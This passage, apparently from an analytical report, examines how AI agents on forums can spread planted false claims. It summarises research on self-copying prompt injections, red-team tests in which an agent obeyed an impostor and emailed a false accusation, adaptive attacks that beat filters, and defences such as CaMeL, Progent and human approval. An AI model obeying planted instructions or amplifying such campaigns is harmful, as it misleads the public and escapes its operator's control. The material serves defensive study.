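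The sites also differ from a covert campaign because each carries a notice that it represents the State of Israel. Parscale told the Examiner that his filings with the US Justice Department disclose the work and that the sites correct false Iranian claims. He denied running a foreign influence campaign. The chatbots in these tests gave their answers only to the person who asked and did not post them publicly.

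Tests of Russian messages have also produced modest results. For an article published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), a writer asked ChatGPT and Copilot why Russia was at war with Ukraine. Both gave mainstream explanations and cited sources such as the UN and Reuters. When pressed for Russian sources, they gave the Kremlin's arguments in quotation marks. This was an informal test by one person, but it shows that a model can repeat propaganda without endorsing it.

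Guardio's *Prompt Inception* shows that a public agent can be made to state a political falsehood: hidden text led Grok to announce that Musk would be the next US president. This was a demonstration, and a person would recognise the claim as false. A campaign that persuaded agents of something more believable might leave little trace, because their posts would look like ordinary opinions and their operators might never learn where those opinions came from. Documented cases might therefore be scarce even if the practice were fairly common.

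### Whether such reach changes minds

Most covert campaigns have reached few real people. An analyst at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue wrote in Lawfare that Spamouflage, a large Chinese operation, posted almost anywhere it could but often got little or no engagement from real audiences. HEAL Security reports that the firm TwoSixTech found that typical fake accounts supporting Russia or China got one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of real followers, but they averaged only 17 to 22 engagements per post.

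A campaign can also reach many people without changing their views. Schroeder and colleagues note that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. This result makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one, which could matter in a close vote. The operation also posted mostly from its own accounts. People who take the threat from agents more seriously argue that readers will respond differently to an assistant they trust, especially if they asked the question themselves.

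In *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), 1,592 people in the United States saw AI fact-checks, which changed the accuracy of their beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Readers who accept a correct verdict because it comes from an AI system may accept a false one for the same reason. If so, a campaign that altered the verdict could gain some of this influence. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their politics, so a well-known agent is not equally credible to everyone.

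X users often ask Grok to check posts. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. This was a 10 per cent sample of requests with certain common wordings, so the full number was about 8,000 a day. Only 3.3 per cent of the questioned posts displayed a Community Note, a short correction written by volunteers that X shows under a post if enough raters with differing views find it helpful. On most of the other posts, Grok's answer was the only verdict from either Grok or Community Notes that readers could see.

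Readers also had little to check Grok's answers against. Only 30.4 per cent named a source or gave a link, while 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8 per cent offered no evidence. A claim from a planted post could easily lose its origin in such answers, much as it does in an agent's notes.

Grok's verdicts were not especially reliable, though this is hard to judge because professional fact-checkers often disagree. In a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Grok's public account agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64 per cent of the time. Wack and Warren cite a later version of the study, with 188 posts, in which the figures were 57.9 per cent for Grok-3 and 59.3 per cent for the fact-checkers. These disagreements include ordinary errors and differences of judgment, so they do not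 measure how often anyone manipulated Grok.

The main counterargument is that each answer reaches few people. If a campaign obtained a thousand Grok replies and each got the median 44 impressions, the total would be 44,000, far below what the Grokking adverts attracted. A few replies under popular posts could account for most of the actual audience, so a campaign would do better to target popular threads than to collect many replies. A bad answer in a quiet thread does little damage beyond the person who asked for it.

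That person may be easier to influence than a passing reader. Bobek and colleagues cite experiments in which personalised conversations with an AI system substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The system responded to each person's reasons, which a single public reply to a stranger cannot do. The woman's agent could do this for her because it has notes about her street and shop. To other forum members, it is just another familiar poster. Nobody seems to have tested whether people find a false claim more believable when such an agent repeats it than when they read the planted posts themselves.

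## How a message passes from agent to agent

If the woman's agent repeats the false claim about the water supplier, other agents may fetch its reply at their next heartbeat, and some may repeat the claim too. Whether the claim stops after a few posts or spreads to thousands depends on how many repeats each post causes on average. Epidemiologists call the equivalent average for infections the reproduction number, *R*.

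### When one post becomes many

On a forum of agents, the reproduction number is the product of three terms:

*R* = readers per post × share who repost × share of reposts that keep the message

Here, a repost is any public reply or new post that takes up the earlier one. The last term is needed because agents usually write in their own words and may drop or reverse the claim.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 agents read each post, 0.4 per cent of them repost it, and 80 per cent of the reposts keep the message. Each post then causes an average of *R* = 200 × 0.004 × 0.8 = 0.64 further posts, and these cause 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41 more. One seed post yields about 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.8 posts in all, including itself, before the spread dies out. If 400 agents read each post, *R* doubles to 1.28 and each generation is larger on average than the one before. After ten generations there would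 be about 50 posts in all, and the number would keep growing until new readers ran out.

A campaign can gain reach even when *R* is below 1. With an *R* of 0.64, a thousand planted posts would lead other people's agents to post about 1,800 more. An *R* above 1 does not guarantee that a message will keep spreading. If agents decide independently, a chain that starts from one post with an *R* of 1.28 dies out by chance about 60 per cent of the time. If the campaign plants ten posts, the chance that all ten chains die out is below 1 per cent.

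How soon a message runs out of new agents to repost it depends on whether 0.4 per cent is each agent's chance of reposting or the share of agents that always repost. In a forum of 10,000 agents that each repost at most once, if every agent has a 0.4 per cent chance of reposting each time it sees the message, about 4,000 would eventually repost it once a chain takes off. If 40 agents always repost and the others never do, *R* still starts at 1.28, but only about 16 agents would repost. Agents that run on the same model share weaknesses, so a real forum probably lies between these cases.

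Votes, injection and persuasion raise different terms.

| | Readers per post | Share who repost | Share that keep the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Main effect, through the site's ranking | Possible small effect, as a sign of approval | None |
| Injection | Only if the planted text also asks for votes | Main effect | Rises if the text dictates the wording |
| Persuasion | Only if persuaded agents also vote | Main effect | Depends on how agents restate the claim |

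An injection spreads from agent to agent only if each reply repeats the injected order. Suppose a planted comment contains an order to praise a water company. If an agent obeys, its reply contains the praise but not the order, so the next agent reads an ordinary opinion, which can only persuade it. Persuasion, by contrast, may become stronger as the message spreads, because each new reply looks like another independent voice and adds to the false consensus.

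### Prompts that copy themselves

Researchers have built prompt injections that include an instruction to copy them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) summarises the earlier laboratory work. Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed such prompts spreading through direct messages between models, and Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025) showed them spreading between email assistants that store incoming mail and consult it when writing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages had also emerged during the adversarial training of its own models. It saw no effects outside the simulated tools.

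*AgentWorm* (2026) projects how fast an attack of this kind could spread by multiplying each agent's contacts per cycle by the attack's success rate. With five contacts, the reproduction number *R* is 5 × 0.84 = 4.20 for the most compliant model and 5 × 0.40 = 2.00 for the most resistant. The success rates come from experiments, but the five contacts are an assumption. Both figures cover only one cycle, but a captured agent keeps spreading the attack until someone cleans it. If operators clean 5 per cent of captured agents in each cycle, the projected *R* rises to between 21 and 32.

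*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured how many other assistants each captured assistant passed a planted goal to. The researchers simulated groups of people who each had an OpenClaw assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not contact each other, but their users exchanged reports and other files. Text planted in one file was designed to make an assistant remember a goal, such as promoting a political agenda, and write both the goal and the copying instructions into later files. In groups of 30, each assistant captured early on passed the goal to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. The average fell below 1 as fewer unaffected assistants remained. By then the attack had reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

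Lack of exposure limited the spread more than resistance did. In the smaller groups that made up the main test, an unaffected assistant that read a contaminated file adopted the goal 69 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. But only 18 to 55 per cent of the files that such assistants read were contaminated. The spread was also uneven. In the large groups, 53 per cent of the assistants that adopted the goal passed it to no others, while the most prolific fifth caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. Over 41 time steps, 14 assistants adopted the goal directly from a single file. A post that stays on a forum's hot list for weeks could spread a goal in a similar way.

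These figures depend on considerable help from the attacker. Captured assistants sent their new files to the attacker's server, which restored the full planted text. In a version without the server, the text degraded at every step. The researchers also needed 4,002 development runs to find a text that spread among assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna, and they stopped a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost.

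### How the message changes on the way

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that agents adopt and then pass on in conversation. In one experiment, they wrote an idea into one agent's standing instructions and had that agent meet others one-on-one. The software wiped the conversation after each meeting, so the new agent kept the idea only if it had written it into its files. If a meeting passes on the idea with probability *p*, the idea keeps spreading when each agent meets more than 1/*p* others, which is equivalent to *R* > 1. When *p* is 0.2, each agent must meet more than five others.

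Some ideas kept spreading for ten steps but lost their content. A text about American dominance first claimed that agents owed their existence to American technology. Several steps later, agents were sharing a note about the processors and operating system they ran on. A text that loses its politics this way is useless to a political campaign, even if it keeps spreading. Many agents were also reluctant to overwrite their default OpenClaw instructions, so they blended the new idea with the old advice to be helpful. Papadopoulos and colleagues found texts that preserved an ideology for longer, often because they included instructions to copy them exactly, but these texts were hard to produce.

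The content also affected whether an idea spread at all. In a team of six coding agents, those running Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted a concern for whales but not the idea that AI should dominate people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also resisted AI supremacy, while Gemini 3 Flash did not. A claim that a water supplier failed a safety test sounds much more ordinary than a call for AI supremacy, so resistance to extreme ideas may not predict how agents would treat it.

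In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) passed ten news articles through chains of 30 GPT-4o agents and checked after each rewrite whether the text still answered ten factual questions. In the main experiment, every agent in a chain had the same persona. The average loss was no more than one answer in 47 of the 210 combinations of persona and article, and more than three in 66. Chains of "young parents" lost 5.5 answers on average, while most chains of experts and neutral journalists lost fewer than two.

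Maurya and colleagues label the larger losses "lies" and "propaganda" based only on thresholds for the number of missing answers. Every agent had to rewrite the article, so the experiment did not measure how many would have chosen to repost it. A campaign's message may be a single sentence, which could survive rewriting better than a news article with ten separate facts.

### What a feed changes

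*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, from August 2026, added votes and a ranked feed. In each of its 448 trials, 12 agents with different personas and opinions spent six rounds writing short posts about a platform policy question and voting on each other's posts. In one version, each agent saw the five most-liked posts from the previous round, while in the control version it saw only the topic.

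The feed made the agents' final posts more alike in wording. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the increase was 0.008 for the four main models and 0.011 for three larger ones. The increases were small but appeared on all four topics. Agents can use the same words and still disagree, so the result doesn't show that their opinions converged. It also doesn't show that ranking caused the increase, because the control agents saw no posts.

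The study also compared one campaign account with four. In every round after the first, each honest agent saw one campaign post and four ordinary posts, so both campaigns had 60 views per trial. On an opinion scale from −3 to +3, four accounts moved the main models 0.057 points further in the campaign's direction than one account did, and the larger models 0.040 points less far. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. However, the models were small, and each agent saw only one campaign post at a time, never a whole thread of agreeing posts like the one the thirty false residents produced.

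### False claims that outlast their authors

A campaign's accounts may disappear, but other agents' notes and articles remain. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens then and compared the result to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

In the main experiment, one agent promoted a false claim to five honest agents. All six could exchange messages with their neighbours, keep private notes and search a small simulated web. In each of ten rounds, the honest agents searched for the claim, chose to accept it, reject it or declare themselves uncertain, and updated their notes. An agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find in the next round. The researchers wrote 540 false claims and tested ten models. The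 following table gives the results for six of the models, averaged over three network layouts.

| Model | Accepted the claim when asked alone | Accepted it after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

Across all the models and layouts, final acceptance ranged from 33.7 to 96.0 per cent. Changing the layout or adding more dishonest agents made little difference. With five dishonest agents, acceptance on Qwen3-8B rose only from 84.4 to 88.5 per cent.

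In a separate test on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers silenced the dishonest agent after round five but left its articles online. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. But acceptance fell from 84.4 to 57.1 per cent when the researchers added articles refuting the claim, and to 27.8 per cent when they sent a correction to every agent. A forum that deletes a campaign's accounts may therefore also need to tell agents that the claim was false.

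The experiment is better evidence that false beliefs persist than that honest agents spread them. Agents that accepted a claim had to publish an article about it, but acceptance stayed high even when the researchers prevented honest agents from publishing. The dishonest agent's own messages and articles were apparently enough to sustain the belief. The agents also had to consider the claim in every round, and the simulated web initially contained no page that mentioned the invented people or products. An agent on a forum, by contrast, could ignore the claim or find a page that contradicted it.

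Yu and colleagues cite a real case in which AI systems had a similar gap in their evidence. In 2026, investigators found that paid services had published many articles online promoting a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants recommended it.

### Live agents with email and Discord

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents outside a simulation. In February 2026, they gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

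In a test after those two weeks, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash and gave it a false warning that a named person was trying to harm the owner and others. She asked Ash to tell all its contacts and to get other agents to write about it on Moltbook. Ash emailed its whole mailing list and more, and several recipients contacted the researcher within minutes. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. The false message reached many readers in a single step, but Ash was following what it took to be its owner's orders, which have an authority that a stranger's forum post normally would not.

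In another case, an outsider persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and save a link to it, then edited the document to add harmful instructions. Ash initially refused about half the time, but eventually complied after the outsider reworded the instructions. It also sent the link to another agent and explained the document without being asked, which is closer to unwitting amplification. Sharing a link keeps the message from changing as agents restate it, since every recipient opens the same document, and it lets the author edit the message later.

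One agent refused when a researcher tried to get it to broadcast a fake system update, because it had decoded the text and found hidden instructions for other agents. Agents can also pass on warnings. An agent called Doug told another, Mira, that a researcher's requests for access to files looked like manipulation, and Mira replied that it would stop complying. But the researchers found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted.

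These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for failures and did not try to estimate rates. They also gave the agents wider access than usual and ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people message an agent directly.

### From simulated societies to real forums

Most of the other evidence comes from simulations, where the instructions given to the agents can produce the behaviour that researchers hope to observe. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), every agent's standard persona is a reasonable person who tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, which makes claims likely to spread.

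*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviewed 576 simulated social experiments and found that 91.1 per cent broke at least one of six rules for a valid design. Six recent models classified about half of the experiments' prompts as steering the agents unnecessarily, though the models agreed only moderately with human reviewers. The models also correctly identified what an experiment was testing in 65.2 per cent of cases, so an agent may produce the behaviour expected of a participant.

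The reviewers repeated five of the experiments with changes to the design. In one about fake news, the original prompt told agents to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs. When the reviewers removed that instruction, the share of agents that believed the fake news fell from 56 to 33 per cent. In another, agents passed a message along a chain and were told to be as accurate as possible. Without that instruction, the meaning drifted faster. Operators are unlikely to ask their agents to copy strangers' posts accurately, so simulations that include this instruction may overstate how well a message survives reposting.

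In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) gave models the profiles of people who had answered three surveys about false claims and asked the models to answer in their place. Belief in a claim and willingness to share it were more closely linked in the models' answers than in the real ones. Whom each person talked to had little effect on the models' answers. A simulation with such agents may overstate how readily belief leads to a repost.

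Not all of these criticisms apply to a forum of agents. *The PIMMUR Principles* objects to simulations in which every participant is a copy of the same model, because human societies are more varied, but many agents on a real forum run on the same few models. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* and the honest agents in the Mandela effect study were not told to favour the false claim, which would have been the crudest form of steering. But both experiments gave agents fixed tasks that exposed them to the planted material, whereas an agent running on a heartbeat schedule can read a post and do nothing.

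The Moltbook data that Jose and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate of *R* through comments. Political propaganda posts with at least one comment had about eight on average, and 6.6 per cent of those comments were also political propaganda, which gives about 0.5 propaganda comments per post. But 69 per cent of all posts on the site had no comments. If the same was true of propaganda posts, the estimate falls to about 0.16. Both estimates are well below 1, and the true value may have been lower still, because some of the propaganda comments probably argued for a different cause.

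This estimate leaves out agents that take up a message in a new post, as some did during Zenity's experiment. To count these, researchers would have to recognise the same message in different words and tell support from criticism. Both proved hard in the early trials of the peer-voted feed study, where a keyword search missed close restatements of a false claim and a measure of similarity in meaning could not separate agreement from rebuttal. Two language models that judged the agents' final positions agreed only 43.6 per cent of the time.

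## Defences inside the agent

An operator can change how her own agent handles what it reads, though she cannot stop other people's agents from repeating a campaign's message. Suppose she asks her agent to post a summary of the week's forum discussions every Sunday. One week, twenty accounts in the same thread, all controlled by one person, praise a supposed leak showing, falsely, that the town's water supplier failed a safety test. One of the comments also contains an instruction, hidden from human readers, for any agent that reads it to publish a post promoting a petition.

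The agent might obey the hidden order and promote the petition. Or it might ignore the order, do what the woman asked and report that residents are alarmed by a failed safety test. Developers design most defences to stop hidden orders.

### Training and written instructions

Developers can train a model to continue with its user's task when outside content contains an instruction. This training requires a steady supply of new attacks, which some developers now generate automatically. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI used self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other, to train an attacking model called GPT-Red, and rewarded it for finding prompt injections.

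Training a model to resist prompt injection protects the operator without any effort on their part, and this protection has improved quickly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 resisted most injections in their developers' tests, and OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. But training only makes a model less likely to obey injected instructions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

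Resistance also varies with the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model used extended reasoning and operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time.

The woman can't retrain a commercial model, but she can give it written instructions, such as a rule that forum posts are information and never commands. Her software can also put labelled markers around each piece of outside text. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested both defences on five models that worked through a computer's command line. The study planted harmful orders in files and other material, and used tasks on which agents had proved especially vulnerable. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 58.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent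 in the full benchmark of 19 models.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Written instructions to ignore planted orders | 14.3% |
| Markers around each piece of outside text | 25.7% |
| Rewording outside text before the agent reads it | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety filter | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a safety filter | 44.0% |

Written instructions were the most effective defence, but their effect on usefulness depended on the model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rose by 42.4 percentage points, probably because planted orders no longer distracted it, while Gemma 3 12B's fell by 16.9 points. The markers lowered Gemma's task completion by 18.3 points, and rewording made two of the five models easier to attack.

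The software around the model also affected whether attacks succeeded. When the researchers repeated 456 successful attacks on the same models running inside Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, only 22.4 per cent worked again.

With a well-trained model and a clear rule against following instructions, the woman's agent would probably leave the petition alone. But that rule doesn't cover praise for a leak, which isn't an instruction. A rule to doubt popular claims might help, since the sceptical agent in the HEARTBEAT experiments was misled far less often than the others.

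### Filters that scan what the agent reads

A filter is usually a smaller model that checks each post before the agent reads it, and removes or flags anything it classifies as an attack. The two filters in the *INFUSE* test let many attacks succeed. Their developers had built them to catch harmful messages in chats, and a planted instruction in a file can look like ordinary technical advice.

Extra safeguards around Opus 4.6 also gave only partial protection. Within 200 attempts on the agent that operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them, according to VentureBeat.

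Filters also remove harmless posts. In the early Moltbook sample, 2.6 per cent of posts contained instructions for agents. A hypothetical filter that caught 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the rest would remove about 23 attacks and 19 harmless posts from every thousand posts. When attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can remove nearly as many harmless posts as attacks. The lost posts might well include warnings about attacks, because members often quote the text they are warning about.

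A defence that scores well on a fixed set of attacks can still fail against attackers who adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against such attackers, including filters, written instructions and specially trained models. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attackers beat most of the 12 more than 90 per cent of the time.

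More recent defences for web agents did no better. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested 10 defensive set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. The attackers, who knew how each defence worked and could revise each attack for up to ten rounds, succeeded about 92 per cent of the time on average in both groups.

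Those attackers could place a pop-up on the page, which a forum member normally can't do. They also received feedback from the defended agent. A campaign could get similar feedback by running its own copy of a popular filter and posting only drafts that passed.

In the woman's case, a filter might remove the comment with the hidden instruction, but the other nineteen would remain because they contain no suspicious commands or code. To reject them as false, the filter would need evidence of whether the supplier had failed a test.

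### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

Instead of trying to recognise malicious text, developers can build an agent in which outside text has no power to choose actions. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this with two models. Applied to the weekly summary, the process described in *CaMeLoT* (2026) would work as follows:

1. A planning model receives the woman's request but no text from the forum. It writes a short program to fetch the week's threads, have them summarised and post the result.
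2. An ordinary piece of software, called an interpreter, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, turns the threads into a summary. The interpreter stores the summary with labels that record where the information came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy check examines the call, its contents and their labels, and allows or blocks it.

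The hidden order cannot make this agent publish a separate post about the petition, because the planning model never processes the comment and the reading model cannot post, even if it follows the order. The labels also help against planted text that tries to change a detail of a legitimate action. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of a changed recipient address, which the policy check can block.

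The reading model could still put the petition into the summary. The operator could set the policy to block links from comments, but it can't block everything from strangers, because that would leave almost nothing in a forum summary.

The false consensus passes every check. In the reading model's summary, many residents are alarmed because the supplier failed a safety test. The label correctly gives the forum as the source, and the policy allows the post because the woman asked for a summary of the forum. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that controls on actions do not prevent misleading summaries. CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded this problem from its scope.

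On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks with planted attacks, none of the attacks that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. However, CaMeL completed only 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and processed nearly three times as much text.

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent. Progent, another defence, checks each tool call against a set of rules and works with existing agents. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of injections on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and added an attack they designed to get round Progent. The following table gives averages over three runs.

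| Simulated service | Attack success without Progent | With Progent | With Progent, adapted attack | Tasks completed without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

On Slack, the most forum-like of these services, Progent more than halved the share of tasks the agent completed. Agents with Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the workspace tests, which involved services such as a calendar, the attacks failed even without Progent. The researchers think this was because most of those tasks involved looking something up, whereas the banking and Slack tasks already involved taking an action. The woman's Sunday task ends with a post, so it is more like the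 Slack tasks.

The adapted attack did worse than the standard one on average, but Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been weak. They used only one small model and eight tasks per service, and their company builds security tools based on this type of defence. The result is encouraging, but stronger attackers have not yet tested Progent as thoroughly as they have tested filters.

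Limiting which tools an agent can use gives less protection on its own. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an agent allowed to send email can still leak data in a plausible message. Likewise, an agent allowed to post on a forum can post for a manipulation campaign.

Designs that track sources also depend on correct labels. If the woman copies a paragraph from the thread into her own request, the system will treat the stranger's words as hers.

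### Human approval before publication

The software can also hold every draft until the operator approves it. The woman would probably notice an unexpected post about a petition and reject it. She might even catch the false claim, because she lives in the town and can phone the council.

How well review works depends on how often she has to do it. Her agent runs 48 times a day, and if it drafted a reply on a quarter of those runs, she would have to review 12 drafts a day. People who face constant requests may start approving them without much thought, a problem known as approval fatigue. One summary a week would be much easier to review, though she would still have to wait for the agent to finish it and then read it before anyone else could see it.

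Reviewers also need to see more than the final text, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that records of an agent's actions are usually too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The woman's draft might read "Residents are worried after the water supplier failed a safety test", without mentioning that the claim came from twenty accounts that cited no test report. A short list of sources beside each doubtful claim would give her a better chance of noticing the problem.

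A separate program should block publication until the user presses a button, rather than relying on the model to ask for permission. In one test by Chen and colleagues, a forged email thread made it look as though the user had approved a request, and the agent sent confidential data to the attacker. Some agents in their tests refused harmful actions only after carrying them out, probably because they had requested several tool calls at once. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 took or attempted unrequested actions more often than GPT-5.5, although this remained rare.

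### Separate sessions and labelled memories

OpenClaw's shared session lets a false claim from a heartbeat run carry over into an unrelated conversation. The agent could instead read the forum in a separate background session and pass only a short report to the main conversation.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who carried out the HEARTBEAT experiments, suggest this change. They also propose making background activity more visible, labelling memories with their sources and checking background memories before using them in sensitive tasks. They tested none of these ideas, but in their control runs a new session prevented misled answers as long as the agent had saved nothing from the forum. Separate sessions would offer little protection if both could freely use the same notes.

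The separation would also make the agent less useful. If the woman asked about a thread the agent had read half an hour earlier, it might have to fetch the thread again. The weekly summary would still contain the false claim, because the background session would both read the thread and write the post. The main benefit would be keeping the thread out of her other conversations.

Source labels could help with the summary if the agent takes notes during the week. A useful note would include the claim, the accounts that made it, the date, a link to the thread and whether the agent had found confirmation. The software should fill in the accounts, date and link automatically, because models often drop such details when they condense a conversation. On Sunday, the agent could reopen the thread and check whether anyone had corrected the claim or the forum had removed the accounts.

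Naming a note's source made little difference to most of the models Kwon tested, so source labels may work better when the software enforces a rule based on them, for example by stopping the agent from posting a stranger's unconfirmed claim as fact.

Related evidence comes from agents that store reusable procedures, called skills. *SKILLHARNESS* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) saved each skill with the conditions under which it was safe to use, and drew on failures and detected risks as well as successes. This reduced the proportion of unsafe skills by 57.1 per cent compared with existing methods. But skills are procedures rather than claims, so the result doesn't show that labels would stop an agent from repeating a false claim.

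### Summarising a thread with a false consensus

None of these tests measured whether an agent would post a fair summary of a thread in which one person controlled most of the accounts. Four changes to how the agent handles claims might help, though the support for them comes mostly from reasoning rather than tests.

If one person wrote twenty posts, an agent should count them as one source, but it usually can't tell that they share an author without reliable information about who controls the accounts.

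A more practical approach is to count evidence instead of accounts. The agent could check how many comments link to a test report, give the date of the test or describe something the author saw. If all twenty comments only praise the leak, they add no evidence. The campaign could respond by forging a report, but this would take more work and give the agent and other members something specific to check.

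**Checking outside the forum.** The agent could look for the test result on the websites of the supplier and the public body that oversees it. The woman should make this check compulsory, because the option to search did little to protect agents in the first HEARTBEAT study. The check could still fail if the campaign has planted pages elsewhere or nobody has published the result. Finding no report of a failed test would not prove that the supplier had passed.

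The agent can attribute the claim to the accounts making it. Its summary could read, "Some accounts say the water supplier failed a safety test, but none has linked to a report, and I found no confirmation." This is more accurate than stating the failure as fact, and it avoids the phrase "twenty residents", which would pass the false consensus on to new readers.

Repeating a claim with attribution still gives the campaign some publicity. Other agents may also drop the attribution when they save the summary to their notes, or give little weight to words like "reportedly". Stating clearly that the claim is unconfirmed should protect both people and agents better than only naming its source.

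The agent could decline to endorse a claim by not upvoting the thread or by leaving the claim out of its summary. This keeps the agent from repeating a campaign's message, but it could also suppress a genuine warning, such as one about unsafe water. Campaigns could exploit the rule by having fake accounts dispute a true claim until agents stop mentioning it.

The agent could reduce this drawback by telling the woman about the claim privately and leaving it out of the public summary. She would still learn that her water might have a problem, and could call the supplier before deciding whether her agent should tell her neighbours.

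## Provenance of accounts and content

The woman's agent can't see who controls the twenty accounts that praised the leak. Provenance is reliable information about where a piece of content, an account or a stored belief came from. Several systems now supply some of this information, each proving something different.

| System | What a successful check shows | What it would show if the woman's agent repeated the false claim |
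|---|---|---|
| Signed media record or watermark | How software made or edited a file | A language model wrote the post |
| Signed web request | Which agent service sent the request | Her agent's provider sent it |
| Delegation credential | For whom an agent acts and what it may do | She allowed it to post on the forum |
| Proof of personhood | A distinct human stands behind the account | She is a real person |
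| Bot label | The account is automated | The account is automated |

Everything in the last column is true, but none of it reveals that the agent got the claim from a campaign.

### Records attached to content

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for recording a file's history. A camera, photo editor or AI image generator writes a list of what it did to the file, adds a digital fingerprint of the contents and signs the result. If anyone later alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. The record shows who vouches for the file's history, but not whether a picture's caption is accurate. It is also easy to lose, for example when somebody takes a screenshot.

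A watermark is part of the content itself, such as faint changes to an image's pixels or a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. It survives some copying, but in text, rewording weakens it, and readers need the right detector to find it.

Neither method helps much with forum posts, which are mostly short, plain text without a signed record. When an agent restates a claim in its own words, it is likely to destroy any watermark in the planted post, and its own model may add a new one. A detector would then correctly report that AI wrote the reply, but that wouldn't distinguish it from the agent's accurate replies. Web pages are no easier to trace. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) notes that they have no standard way to declare their origin, what they derive from or how much people oversaw their production.

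### From a key to a checked signature

Websites usually recognise automated visitors by their IP address or by the name their software gives, which anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses digital signatures instead. A private key creates the signature, and a matching public key lets others check it. Applied to the woman's agent, the process that Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe would work as follows:

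1. The company that provides her agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its website.
2. Before the agent contacts the forum, its software signs a short text that includes the forum's domain name, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature was created and will expire. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours.
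3. The agent sends its request with the signature and the key's address attached.
4. The forum's server fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it has already stored.
5. The server checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are valid, the forum can record, limit or block requests from that provider.

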